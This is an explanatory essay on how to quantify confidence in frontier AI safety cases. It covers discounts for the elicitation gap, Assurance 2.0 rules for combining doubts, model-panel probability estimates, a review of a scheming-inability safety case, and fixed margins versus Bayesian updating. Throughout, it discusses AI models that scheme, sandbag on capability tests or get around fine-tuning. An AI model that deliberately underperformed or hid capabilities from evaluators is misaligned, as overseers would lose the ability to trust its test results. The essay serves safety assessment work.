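Goemans and colleagues ask for more elicitation effort when the attacker is more sophisticated. The most demanding standard is to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains tail off. Even then, attackers may keep their own improvements secret, and a state may hold private data on vulnerabilities that would make better training material. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative capability thresholds to address both problems.

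### Three places for a discount

A conservative threshold provides a safety margin. With the apprentice baseline at 20%, the developer might require the upper bound on the system's success rate to be below 10%. The system would then have to fail 29 tasks out of 29 instead of 14 out of 14. This margin covers an elicitation gap of up to ten percentage points.

The discount can also go into a side claim. An assessor might be only 90% confident that the tasks are representative and the elicitation adequate, and carry that 90% into the rest of the argument. The developer then knows what to work on, such as having a second team try to beat the first team's score.

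Finally, the assessor can discount confidence in the top claim itself. Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats every claim as simply true, and they suggest assigning each one a probability and using these to calculate the probability of the top claim. A flat discount is easier, but the developer can't tell which new evidence would reverse it.

A developer that uses more than one of these discounts may count the same doubt twice, for example by lowering both the threshold and its confidence in the elicitation because attackers may have better tools. Missing a doubt altogether is more dangerous. This can happen when the people who set the threshold assume that the evaluators have dealt with poor elicitation, while the evaluators assume that the threshold allows for it. A safety case should therefore record which doubt each discount is meant to cover.

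### Assurance 2.0 and the 99.3% result

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried the claim-by-claim approach on part of the template. They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by John Rushby of the research institute SRI and Robin Bloomfield, one of the City researchers behind the worst-case bound for nuclear software.

The method has three stages. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that the evidence is strong enough and each claim follows from those below it. They then search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if true. A defeater may be that the claim is false, that the evidence is poor, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim. Until someone resolves it, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported, whatever their probabilities. Finally,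 assessors decide whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

Barrett and colleagues expanded the novel-attack branch. They supposed that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days, before it did more than $1 billion of damage. That requires three things:

- monitoring detects the attack within one day;
- the developer revises the safety case within five days of that;
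- it takes the system offline within one more day.

One of their defeaters is that executives under pressure might not follow the emergency protocol, even if it worked in a rehearsal.

Assurance 2.0 then offered two rules for combining confidence in claims that must all be true. Under the "sum of doubts" rule, the assessor adds up the doubts (100% minus the confidence in each claim) and subtracts the total from 100%. Under the product rule, she multiplies the confidences. With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in the three steps, the doubts add up to 115%, so the first rule gives zero. The product rule gives about 22%.

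The product rule assumes that the claims are independent. The sum of doubts does not, although Barrett and colleagues say it does, because the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. The sum gives the worst case, in which no two claims are ever false together. If one underfunded team ran all three steps, the failures might coincide, and confidence in the whole could be as high as 48%.

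Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. It has seven components, three of them links from evidence to a claim and four of them side claims. If each has the same doubt d, or the same confidence p, the two rules give:

1 − 7d = 0.95, so d = 0.71% and each component needs 99.29%

p^7 = 0.95, so p = 99.27%

The next table extends the calculation to larger arguments. Where the two rules differ, the sum of doubts comes first.

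| Components | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each is 99% | Overall confidence if each is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 93% | 65% or 70% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 80% or 82% | 0% or 36% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 50% or 61% | 0% or 8% |

Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach 99.3% confidence on questions such as how executives will behave in a crisis. Their doubt seems right, but the figure comes from a calculation that treats seven components as equally doubtful, and it does not measure any real system. It also applies to monitoring and shutdown, not capability tests.

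The same arithmetic applies to the branch with the tests. Even with one suite of tasks and one way of running them, that branch depends on at least eight uncertain claims. They concern the choice of risk models, the tasks, the baseline, the evaluation set-up, ordinary elicitation, sandbagging, and whether the lists of things to check are complete. Goemans and colleagues assume two of these claims without evidence. An assessor who was 95% confident in each of the eight could claim only 60% to 66% confidence overall, so taking five or ten points off the top claim would be much too small a discount.

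### Asking language models for the probabilities

Each piece of evidence needs a probability. The Delphi method produces one by collecting estimates from a panel of experts, showing them a summary and letting them revise. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. In the final average, they gave more weight to instances whose estimates changed less between rounds.

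They tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and all with known answers. On these questions, the panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters and was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The humans had an advantage because the comparison used their last forecasts, sometimes made with more than six months of extra news.

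Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 40% of the events had happened, the panel could have been perfectly calibrated by answering 40% every time, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel also differed most from the human forecasters on fast-moving political and organisational questions. Whether a company would withdraw a profitable model is a similar question.

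Barrett and colleagues then had the panel estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth defeater, that a scheming model might get around fine-tuning, was put at 19%. Over ten repeats, each estimate had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but 50 copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same errors. Giving more weight to the steadiest instances doesn't correct shared errors.

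The estimates are more useful for deciding which defeaters to investigate first, because a wrong ranking would waste some effort, while a wrong probability in the final calculation could help clear a dangerous system. Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with defeaters that are likely to hold, easy to settle and damaging to the top claim.

### A probability in the claim and confidence in the argument

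So far the top claim has been a plain statement with a confidence attached. A claim can also contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with the confidence in the claim. RobotCorp, the fictional company in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), is a suitable setting for showing the difference. It makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use a frontier AI agent to write product code. The paper considers the danger of scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

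Suppose RobotCorp's top claim is that the probability of harm is below 1 in 10,000, and its assessors are 95% confident in the argument. The 1 in 10,000 is the risk if the argument is right, and the 95% is the probability that it is right. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two like this:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if it is wrong

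| Confidence in the argument | Overall risk if a wrong argument means a 1% chance of harm | Overall risk if it means certain harm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 in 10,000 | 501 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 2 in 10,000 | 101 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 |

The last column is the nuclear engineers' worst-case bound, and the middle one adds a backup claim that limits the chance of harm to 1%. An executive who hears "1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence" might reasonably think the risk is about 1 in 10,000, but even with the 1% limit it is six times that.

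A developer can also make a weaker claim with more confidence. If RobotCorp claimed only 1 in 1,000 but was 99% confident, the overall risk would be 11 in 10,000 on the milder assumption, which is worse than the 6 in 10,000 for the stronger claim. If a wrong argument meant certain harm, the risk would be 110 in 10,000, which is much better than the stronger claim's 501. As with the integrity levels, the better choice depends on how high the risk would be if the argument failed.

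With sparse tests, sampling error can go inside the claim, as in "the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 13.9%". The chance that sandbagging or a poor scaffold spoiled all the tests belongs in the confidence attached to the argument. If a developer reports only a single figure of 95%, readers can't tell which of these doubts it covers. For developers who want a probability for the system itself, Bloomfield and Rushby advise building it into the argument and justifying it there.

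In the RobotCorp trial, researchers played the roles of people in the company. They designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands a safety case, such as asking the decision-maker to predict how the case would change if one item of evidence became weaker. They have not yet tried these tests on decision-makers, so it is still unknown whether executives would handle the two probabilities correctly.

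### Different rules for different arguments

In the same December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the sum-of-doubts and product rules for general use. Both rules give low confidence in the top claim of any large argument, almost regardless of what the argument contains. They also penalise thoroughness, because each extra claim with any doubt lowers that confidence.

Logically, every claim in the argument must be true, but claims can support a conclusion in different ways. Under the new method, the rule depends on which concerns about the conclusion each claim removes. The table applies each rule to three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

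| How the claims support the conclusion | Rule | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about how they are related | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional confidences | 76% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | Weighted average | 86.5% |
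| Each addresses the same concerns, and they overlap completely | Highest single confidence | 90% |
| Each addresses the same concerns by independent means | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

(For the third row, Bloomfield and Rushby assume conditional confidences of 89% and 95% for the second and third claims.)

The same three confidences can give an overall figure anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, so choosing the rule for combining them can matter more than refining the estimates. The most favourable rule, multiplying the doubts, is also the easiest to misuse. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a developer is 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an automated analysis. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, which raises confidence to 99.5%. But the developer also needs a side claim that the two methods are independent. With 90%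 confidence in that claim, the overall figure falls to about 89.5%, lower than testing alone seemed to provide.

An assessor using the cyber template can also overstate her confidence by treating related doubts as independent. If an attack requires both finding and exploiting a vulnerability, she only has to show that the system lacks one of these skills. If she is 90% confident that it lacks each one, multiplying the two 10% doubts gives 99% confidence that it lacks at least one. But if half of each doubt comes from the possibility that one poor scaffold hid both skills, and the rest is independent, the chance that the system has both is about 5.3%, and her confidence should be about 94.7%.

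Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the seven-day example. Each step depends on the one before, so the right rule is to multiply the conditional confidences. They read the original estimates as already conditional, which gives the same 22%. They still multiply the confidences in side claims, so each of the seven components still needs about 99.3%. The new method helps arguments with several independent lines of support, and this argument has only one.

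Doubt about a side claim also limits how much confidence the evidence beneath it can support. If an assessor is 90% confident that the elicitation was adequate, no number of failed tasks can raise her confidence in the conclusion above 90%. Shared failure limited what clean red-team results could show in the same way.

For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, which software updates as evidence comes in. In their example, a program passes its tests, but the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is right, may be faulty. With invented figures, a correct program passes 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33% of the time. Passing raises confidence that the program is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%. Most of that confidence was there before the test, which only reduced the odds of a faulty program by a factor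 of three.

If the developer first checks that the specification is easy to test against, which makes a sound oracle more likely, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time. A pass then reduces the odds that the program is incorrect by a factor of more than seven. Evaluators of AI systems have the same reason to check their tests before adding more. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors should consider how much the evidence changed their belief as well as how strong that belief ended up, because a strong prior can make a weak test look good.

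### The objection to quantified confidence

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments and found that all of them could give implausible results. According to Barrett and colleagues (2025), the two also objected that supporters usually illustrate the methods with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. They concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

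In one of their counterexamples, a conclusion depends on many claims, one of them very weak. Suppose 19 claims have 99% confidence and the twentieth has 10%. A plain average gives 94.6%, which almost hides the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using Assurance 2.0 would never get as far as the average, because they would reject the 10% claim when they checked the argument's logic.

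That deals with the extreme case but not milder ones. If assessors accepted the twentieth claim at 60%, the average would still be 97%. Barrett and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 sets no general threshold for how strong evidence must be, so whether the logical check catches such a claim depends on the assessors. For misuse, weighting each type of attack by how common it is today also assumes that attackers won't switch to the type the system helps with most.

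Graydon and Holloway also showed that averages can depend on how someone divides the argument. Two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller claims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, though nothing about the system has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived and say that smaller claims would have less evidence behind them. Their weighted rule is a better answer, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten new claims share the weight of the one they replaced.

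Bloomfield and Rushby have a stronger reply to a third example, in which a system is judged safe if its developer has eliminated every hazard on a list. In one published method, cutting confidence that the list is complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence that the system is safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence that the list is complete, so the same cut lowers their result from 89.9% to almost zero.

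These replies defend the method against particular counterexamples, but they don't validate it. To check a 95% confidence figure, someone would need a record of many claims that assessors had rated at 95% and how many of them turned out to be true. That record will be tiny for claims about catastrophes. Assessors could start with claims that can be checked soon, such as whether a second team will get a higher score from the same model.

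Practitioners are also sceptical. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work on safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby present their method as an additional tool for comparing arguments and deciding where to focus effort, and the present evidence doesn't support using it for more than that. An assessor can reasonably use it to find the weakest part of a safety case, but shouldn't release a system because the top claim came out at 95% rather than 90%.

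### When an argument is not ready for a number

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. It argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini's test results suggested it did not have both. An outside team that included Bloomfield reviewed the case using Assurance 2.0. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports several faults in the safety case's structure.

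The top claim was incomplete. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included any single incident causing losses above $1 billion. It was also unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The same test results might justify high confidence in the claim if a small team uses the bare model, but much less if the whole company uses it with tools.

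Some argument steps also had no warrant, the side claim that explains why the step is valid. For instance, to base a claim about deployment on failed stealth tests, a developer has to argue that the model would do no better with the tools and information it has in real use. If the case never states that claim, an assessor has nowhere to record her doubt about it, and a calculation that includes only the stated claims treats it as certain.

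Finally, DeepMind listed some defeaters itself but left them unresolved. It said the case would still hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. The reviewers therefore did not assess confidence in the top claim.

They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it only as research. They also had little contact with the company, which may have had answers it did not publish. A research paper can reasonably leave defeaters open, but even a research argument needs a defined top claim. DeepMind could fix the definitions and add the missing warrants by rewriting the case. To resolve the defeaters, it would need new evidence, changes to the system or its safeguards, or a reasoned decision to accept the risk.

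## The same test results under a fixed discount and under Bayesian updating

Once a safety case has a clear top claim, an assessor still has to decide how to discount the test results that support it. The invented example in this section applies a fixed discount and Bayesian updating to the same set of results.

A model attempts 20 independent tasks and succeeds at two. The safety case requires 95% confidence that the model's success rate would be below 30% when used by an attacker skilled at eliciting its capabilities. The assessor must therefore allow for sampling error, because 20 tasks is a small sample, and for the elicitation gap, because the attacker may get better performance from the model than the evaluators did.

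### Two successes in 20 tasks

With a fixed margin, the assessor adds a set number of points to the measured 10%. Two possible margins come from METR (2024), which reports that METR's own work added 8 points to GPT-4's score and OpenAI's post-training added 26. The model passes with the 8-point margin, which gives 18%, but fails with the 26-point margin, which gives 36%. The assessor can't determine from the 20 results which margin to use.

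With Bayesian updating, she starts from a uniform prior, and the two successes and 18 failures turn it into Beta(3, 19). Its 95% upper bound is 27.1%, so the model passes narrowly. But this assumes that an attacker would get the same performance from the model as the evaluators did.

Suppose she thinks the gap averages 8 points, with a standard deviation of 5, which is slightly wider than the statistical uncertainty in METR's own figure. If she treats both quantities as normally distributed and independent, the averages add and so do the variances (in percentage points):

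- success rate in the test: average 13.64, standard deviation 7.16
- elicitation gap: average 8, standard deviation 5
- success rate for the attacker: average 21.64, standard deviation √(7.16² + 5²) = 8.73
- 95% upper bound: 21.64 + 1.645 × 8.73 = 36.0

The model now fails. The normal approximation gives a slightly low figure because Beta(3, 19) has a long upper tail, and a calculation that keeps the tail gives about 37%. The approximation also leaves about a 5% chance that the attacker would do worse than the evaluators, which is possible, but a safety case shouldn't count on it.

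The 26-point margin and the full calculation both give 36%, but this is a coincidence. METR's 26 points are the measured effect of post-training on a base model, whereas the calculation's 26 points, from 10% to 36%, are mostly sampling error.

### Ten times as many tasks

Now suppose the model succeeds at 20 of 200 tasks. The observed rate is still 10%, but the evidence for it is much better.

| Method | 2 of 20 | 20 of 200 |
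|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 8 points | 18%, pass | 18%, pass |
| Fixed margin of 26 points | 36%, fail | 36%, fail |
| Updating, no elicitation gap | 27%, pass | 14%, pass |
| Updating, uncertain gap | 36%, fail | 27%, pass |

The results under the fixed margins are the same as before because those margins use only the observed rate. The result of updating with an uncertain gap changes from a fail to a pass. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the gap, which the tests did not measure, so even unlimited tasks with the same 10% rate would lower the upper bound only from 27.3% to 26.2%.

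The assessor may also doubt that the tests are informative at all. Suppose she allows a 10% chance that the model was sandbagging or that some other shared failure spoiled every result. In that case she falls back on what she believed without the tests, and the uniform prior gives a 30% chance that the success rate is below 30%. With 200 tasks, her confidence that the model is below the threshold was 98.4% if the tests work. It becomes:

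0.9 × 98.4% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 92%

The claim fails again. As with clean red-team results, shared failure limits her confidence, here to 93%, however many more tests of the same kind she runs. The calculation also keeps the 10% fixed whatever the score, but a low score should raise it if a shared failure tends to produce low scores.

A flat confidence discount is even harsher. If the assessor subtracted ten percentage points from every confidence figure, even certainty would become 90%, and no model could meet a 95% standard.

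### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows her confidence that the attacker's success rate is below 30%. The claim requires 95% confidence. Each row changes one input and leaves the others as they were, using the normal approximation wherever there is a gap.

| Change | 2 of 20 | 20 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform prior, gap of 8 ± 5 points, tests certain to work) | 83% | 98.4% |
| Prior includes ten earlier tasks, all failed | 96% | 98.7% |
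| Prior includes ten earlier tasks, three successes | 65% | 97.5% |
| No elicitation gap | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Gap averages 12 points | 69% | 92% |
| Gap averages 8 points, standard deviation 10 | 75% | 87% |
| 5% chance that the tests are misleading | 80% | 94.9% |
| 10% chance | 78% | 92% |
| 20% chance | 72% | 85% |

With 20 tasks, the choice between two ordinary priors changes her confidence by 31 points, and the more favourable prior turns a fail into a narrow pass. With 200 tasks, the same choice changes her confidence by about one point. The prior is therefore worth arguing about mainly when tests are sparse.

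Even with 200 tasks, confidence still depends on the gap and the chance of misleading tests. Doubling the uncertainty about the gap lowers confidence by about 11 points, and a 10% chance of misleading tests lowers it by about seven. Which input matters more depends on how far each one moves, and someone who thought a shared failure very unlikely would rank the gap much higher. Both inputs have to come from somewhere other than the 200 results, for example from a second team's attempt to beat the first team's score, or from models known to be hiding a capability.

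Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the test results alone determine the error bars. They warn that an informative prior gives tighter intervals but may be arbitrary, and that people rarely know enough to choose the right one. That is a good reason to use a uniform prior for the success rate, but not to omit a prior for the elicitation gap, because omitting it amounts to assuming that the gap is zero.

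### The beliefs behind a fixed margin

A fixed margin involves no stated prior, but an assessor can work out what she would have to believe for its verdict to be right. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, review this way of using Bayes' theorem backwards:

prior odds = posterior odds / likelihood ratio

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1950 and illustrated it with extrasensory perception. If the power never fails, someone who has it is ten times more likely to guess a random digit correctly than someone who does not. Three correct guesses in a row therefore multiply the odds that the guesser has the power by 1,000. A person who still thinks the power unlikely must have started with odds below 1 in 1,000, and can then ask whether such strong scepticism was reasonable.

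The same reasoning applies to the assessor's 8-point margin, which had to cover sampling error as well as the gap. If she starts from a uniform prior, sampling error alone adds 17 points with 20 tasks, which takes the upper bound to 27.1%. The safety case needs a bound below 30%, so the pass is justified only if she is sure that the gap is below 2.9 points.

With 200 tasks, sampling error raises the bound only to 14.1%, so the pass would be justified even if the gap were known to be 15 points. The same 8-point margin therefore implies very different beliefs about elicitation depending on how many tasks the evaluators ran. The assessor may not notice this because both calculations give 18%.

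| Verdict of the fixed margin | Beliefs that would justify it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 points, 2 of 20: pass | A uniform prior and a gap known to be below 2.9 points |
| | Or a gap of 8 ± 5 points and a favourable prior, such as ten earlier failures |
| 8 points, 20 of 200: pass | A uniform prior, a gap of 8 ± 5 points, and less than a 4.9% chance that the tests are misleading |
| 26 points, 20 of 200: fail | An average gap above about 10.7 points, with the same standard deviation |
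| | Or a gap of 8 ± 5 points and more than a 4.9% chance that the tests are misleading |

An assessor who uses a margin can check whether the beliefs in the table that would justify her verdict are defensible, though they may not be her own, since several sets of beliefs can justify the same verdict. The assumption that the gap is known to be below 2.9 points is hard to defend when METR's best estimate was 8, with an uncertainty range of about zero to 16. The 20-task pass therefore needs a favourable prior, and the developer should say where that prior comes from.

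Some statisticians object that working backwards invites cheating, because a person can choose whatever prior gives the answer they want. Held and colleagues report the reply that such cheating is not inevitable. In a safety case, though, a developer could find the most modest-looking prior that yields a pass and present it as its honest opinion. The calculation is safer when a reviewer uses it to find out what a margin depends on and compares that with the evidence.

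### What each method assumes

| Assumption | Fixed margin | Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|
| Task independence | The margin covers the sampling error of however many independent tasks there really are | Every task counts as independent, unless the assessor models how the tasks are related |
| Representativeness | The test tasks are at least as easy for the model as the attacker's, or the margin covers the difference | The same, except that the difference can go into the distribution for the gap |
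| Elicitation | The margin is large enough for the gap after sampling error has used part of it | The distribution for the gap is about right, especially its upper end |
| Honesty of the model | The model is hiding no more than the margin covers | The chance of misleading tests is about right, and so is the belief the assessor falls back on |
| Stability over time | Later improvements will not use up the rest of the margin before the next test | The same, unless the assessor raises and widens the gap as time passes |

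If the 20 tasks are variants of a few problems, they may provide only as much information as one success in ten. The uniform-prior bound is then 36% rather than 27%, before any allowance for elicitation, and an assessor who used the simple formula would have passed the model in error. The fixed margin still gives 18%, so it doesn't account for the similarity between tasks either.

Both methods must also assume that past measurements of the gap apply to the present model. Drug regulators face a very similar problem when a company tests a new drug against an existing one instead of a placebo. The company has to work out from older trials how much better than a placebo the existing drug is, which means assuming that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Regulators call this the constancy assumption. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline non-inferiority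 and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* compares a fixed margin with a "synthesis" method, which combines the old and new data in one calculation, and concludes that both depend heavily on constancy and on a fair choice of historical trials.

The example likewise assumes that a gap measured on GPT-4 in 2024 applies to a model from another developer two years later. Trial designers can at least compare patients, doses and standards of care, but AI evaluators have fewer ways to tell whether better prompting would help two models by a similar amount.

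The EU's code of practice addresses the elicitation and honesty rows. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes the relevant appendix, which requires developers who sign the code to use elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and that match what potential misusers could do. A developer who meets this standard has reason to use a smaller gap and a lower chance of misleading tests, but the code doesn't supply the numbers, so how much smaller and lower is still a matter of judgement.

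### The case for a discount set in advance

If a developer publishes a fixed margin before it runs a test, anyone can check the result by adding two numbers, and the developer can't quietly reduce the margin after a disappointing score. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point about the EU code, noting that criteria set in advance stop developers from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a deployment decision.

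Simplicity also matters when nobody can postpone the decision. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell study the engineering practice of multiplying an expected load by a fixed number. They argue that such a rule is a way to reach decisions and doesn't define what makes a decision right. Engineers use it partly because it's easy to apply and partly because they can't or won't wait for better data. A developer with 20 test results and a release date is in much the same position.

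This argument is strong against updating as people might do it under pressure. In the example, a developer who failed with a uniform prior could pass by deciding, after seeing the score, that ten failures by an earlier model were relevant. A gap distribution leaves even more room for adjustment, because few outsiders could say whether its standard deviation should be 5 or 3.

However, a developer can remedy this by committing to a prior in advance, which is as easy as committing to a margin. Before testing begins, it could publish the prior, the distribution for the gap, the chance of misleading tests and the code. The check would then take minutes instead of seconds, but the developer would have no more freedom than under a fixed margin.

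Committing to a margin in advance also does not make it adequate. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation, later gains in capability, safeguard failures and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Signatories must describe it in a report to the EU's AI Office before they release the model. The code sets no size and requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so one developer could choose 8 points and another 26. The arithmetic would be correct in both cases, so the office would have to judge the developers' reasons for their choices.

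A developer who knows roughly how its model will score can also choose a margin that lets the model pass. EMA warns companies against doing this. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out an important loss of benefit, the company should admit that rather than pick a margin it can meet. Likewise, if the AI developer's honest allowance for the gap makes the model fail, the developer should report that 20 tasks are too few.

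### The case for updating

Under Bayesian updating with an uncertain gap, the model fails when tested on 20 tasks but passes when tested on 200, so a developer who believes its model is safe has a reason to run more tests. The fixed 8-point margin gives no such reason, because the model has already passed. Under the fixed 26-point margin, the model fails however many tasks the developer adds, unless its score falls.

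More tasks improve decisions made with a fixed margin because they make the observed rate more accurate. Suppose the attacker's true success rate is 35% and the gap is exactly 8 points, so the model's true rate in the test is 27%. An 8-point margin would wrongly pass this model 34% of the time with 20 tasks and about 5% of the time with 200. But a reader who sees only "18%, pass" can't tell whether the result came from 20 tasks or 200.

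With Bayesian updating, assessors can also see why they disagree. If two assessors get 98% and 92% from the same 200 results, they can trace the difference to a 10% chance that the tests are misleading, then discuss what would change that probability. Under a fixed discount, assessors who prefer different margins can't tell from the margins alone whether they disagree about elicitation, sampling error, honesty or how cautious to be.

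The usual reply is that the inputs look more precise than they are. Nobody has measured a 10% chance of sandbagging, yet the calculation turns it into a confidence figure that readers may mistake for a measurement. This criticism is fair for any single figure but weaker against a table like the one above, which shows that the verdict changes within the range of reasonable inputs. Assessors can also respond by using the worst-case priors that nuclear engineers use, which require them to specify fewer beliefs, though still some.

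This criticism also applies to a fixed margin, because choosing 8 points involves the same unmeasured quantities. EFSPI (2025), a federation of statisticians in the European pharmaceutical industry, makes a similar complaint about draft guidance from the US drug regulator. It says the guidance sometimes treats the fixed margin's inefficiency as a useful discount, and elsewhere wrongly claims that the synthesis method has problems the fixed margin avoids. In its view, the two methods differ only in how they combine the uncertainty in the old and new data.

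### Updating on sampling error, with a fixed allowance for bias

An assessor can use each method for the kind of doubt it handles best. Sampling error follows from the number of tasks and successes, so updating deals with it well. The elicitation gap depends on facts outside the test, and a figure agreed in advance is harder to manipulate. A hybrid rule would work like this:

1. Before testing, the developer and a reviewer agree on the prior, the confidence level and an allowance for bias, and record which doubts the allowance covers.
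2. After testing, the assessor calculates the upper bound from the results alone.
3. She adds the allowance and compares the total with the threshold.
4. She reports separately how likely it is that the tests are misleading, and what evidence supports that figure.

With an allowance of 8 points, two successes in 20 tasks give 27.1% plus 8 points, or about 35%, and the model fails. Twenty successes in 200 tasks give 14.1% plus 8 points, or about 22%, and it passes. Full Bayesian updating with an uncertain gap gives the same verdicts.

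The next table compares how often this rule and a plain 8-point margin would pass two models if the true gap were exactly 8 points.

| Attacker's true success rate | Margin, 20 tasks | Hybrid, 20 tasks | Margin, 200 tasks | Hybrid, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (at the threshold) | 54% | 5% | 47% | 5% |
| 18% | 96% | 39% | over 99% | over 99% |

A plain margin passes a model right at the threshold about half the time, however many tasks there are, because it doesn't allow for sampling error. The hybrid rule limits this to 5% of the time, but it fails many acceptable models when developers test too little. With 20 tasks, it fails 61% of models whose true rate is 18%, which is comfortably below the threshold, and with 200 tasks it fails hardly any of them.

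Criticality safety, the work of preventing accidental chain reactions in stored or processed nuclear material, already uses a limit built this way. Analysts use software to calculate a number k, which must stay below 1 for a chain reaction to die out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FCSS ISG-10* describes how plants first run the software on laboratory experiments known to be exactly critical (k = 1). Analysts use the differences between the calculated and true values to estimate the software's bias and the uncertainty in that bias. They subtract both from 1, along with a further margin for unknown errors. If the bias and its uncertainty were 0.01 each and the further margin 0.05, the calculated k would have to stay below 0.93.

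*Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (Clarity, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) describes current techniques for estimating the bias, which require experiments similar to the planned use. AI evaluators have few such experiments, because for most dangerous tasks they don't know what the model could do at its best. The further margin has a weaker basis even in nuclear work. People also call it an "administrative" or "arbitrary" margin, according to a draft of the guidance in the Federal Register (2005), and the guidance offers little help in justifying its size. So the precedent supports the structure of the hybrid rule more than any particular number in it.

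The allowance is the hardest part to set. At 8 points it equals the average gap, so the true gap would be larger in about half of cases. A more cautious assessor might use the 95% upper limit of her gap distribution, which is 16.2 points. The 200-task result then comes to 30.4% and fails, although full Bayesian updating on the same beliefs gives 27.3% and passes. The fixed discount gives the higher figure because it adds two upper limits, which assumes that both errors are large at once, and that is less likely than either being large alone.

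Fixed margins in drug trials have the same property when the company bases them on the lower limit of the old results. In a worked example, EMA estimates that a new drug beats a placebo by 18 points. The 95% interval runs from 9.0 to 27.0 with the fixed margin and from 11.3 to 24.7 with the synthesis method. The agency accepts that the extra width gives some protection if constancy fails. But nobody knows before the trial how much protection it will give, so the agency may still expect the company to add an explicit discount. The three extra points in the AI example are also an accident of the arithmetic, so an assessor who wants protection against some further error should add an explicit allowance for it.

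The developer and reviewer will also need to revise the allowance as models and attackers' tools change. They can avoid tuning it to the results by revising it on a schedule, before the next test. The EU code already requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

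Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, recommend a similar split between the two methods for engineering in general. They consider probabilistic methods particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, and safety factors indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Deliberate underperformance may be such a danger, but an allowance of 8 or 16 points wouldn't cover it, because a model that can hide an ability may hide all of it. The hybrid rule therefore requires a separate figure for the chance that the tests are misleading. In the 200-task example, that chance has to be below about 5% for the claim to hold. A developer that can't support a figure that low needs safeguards that would work even if the model were capable.
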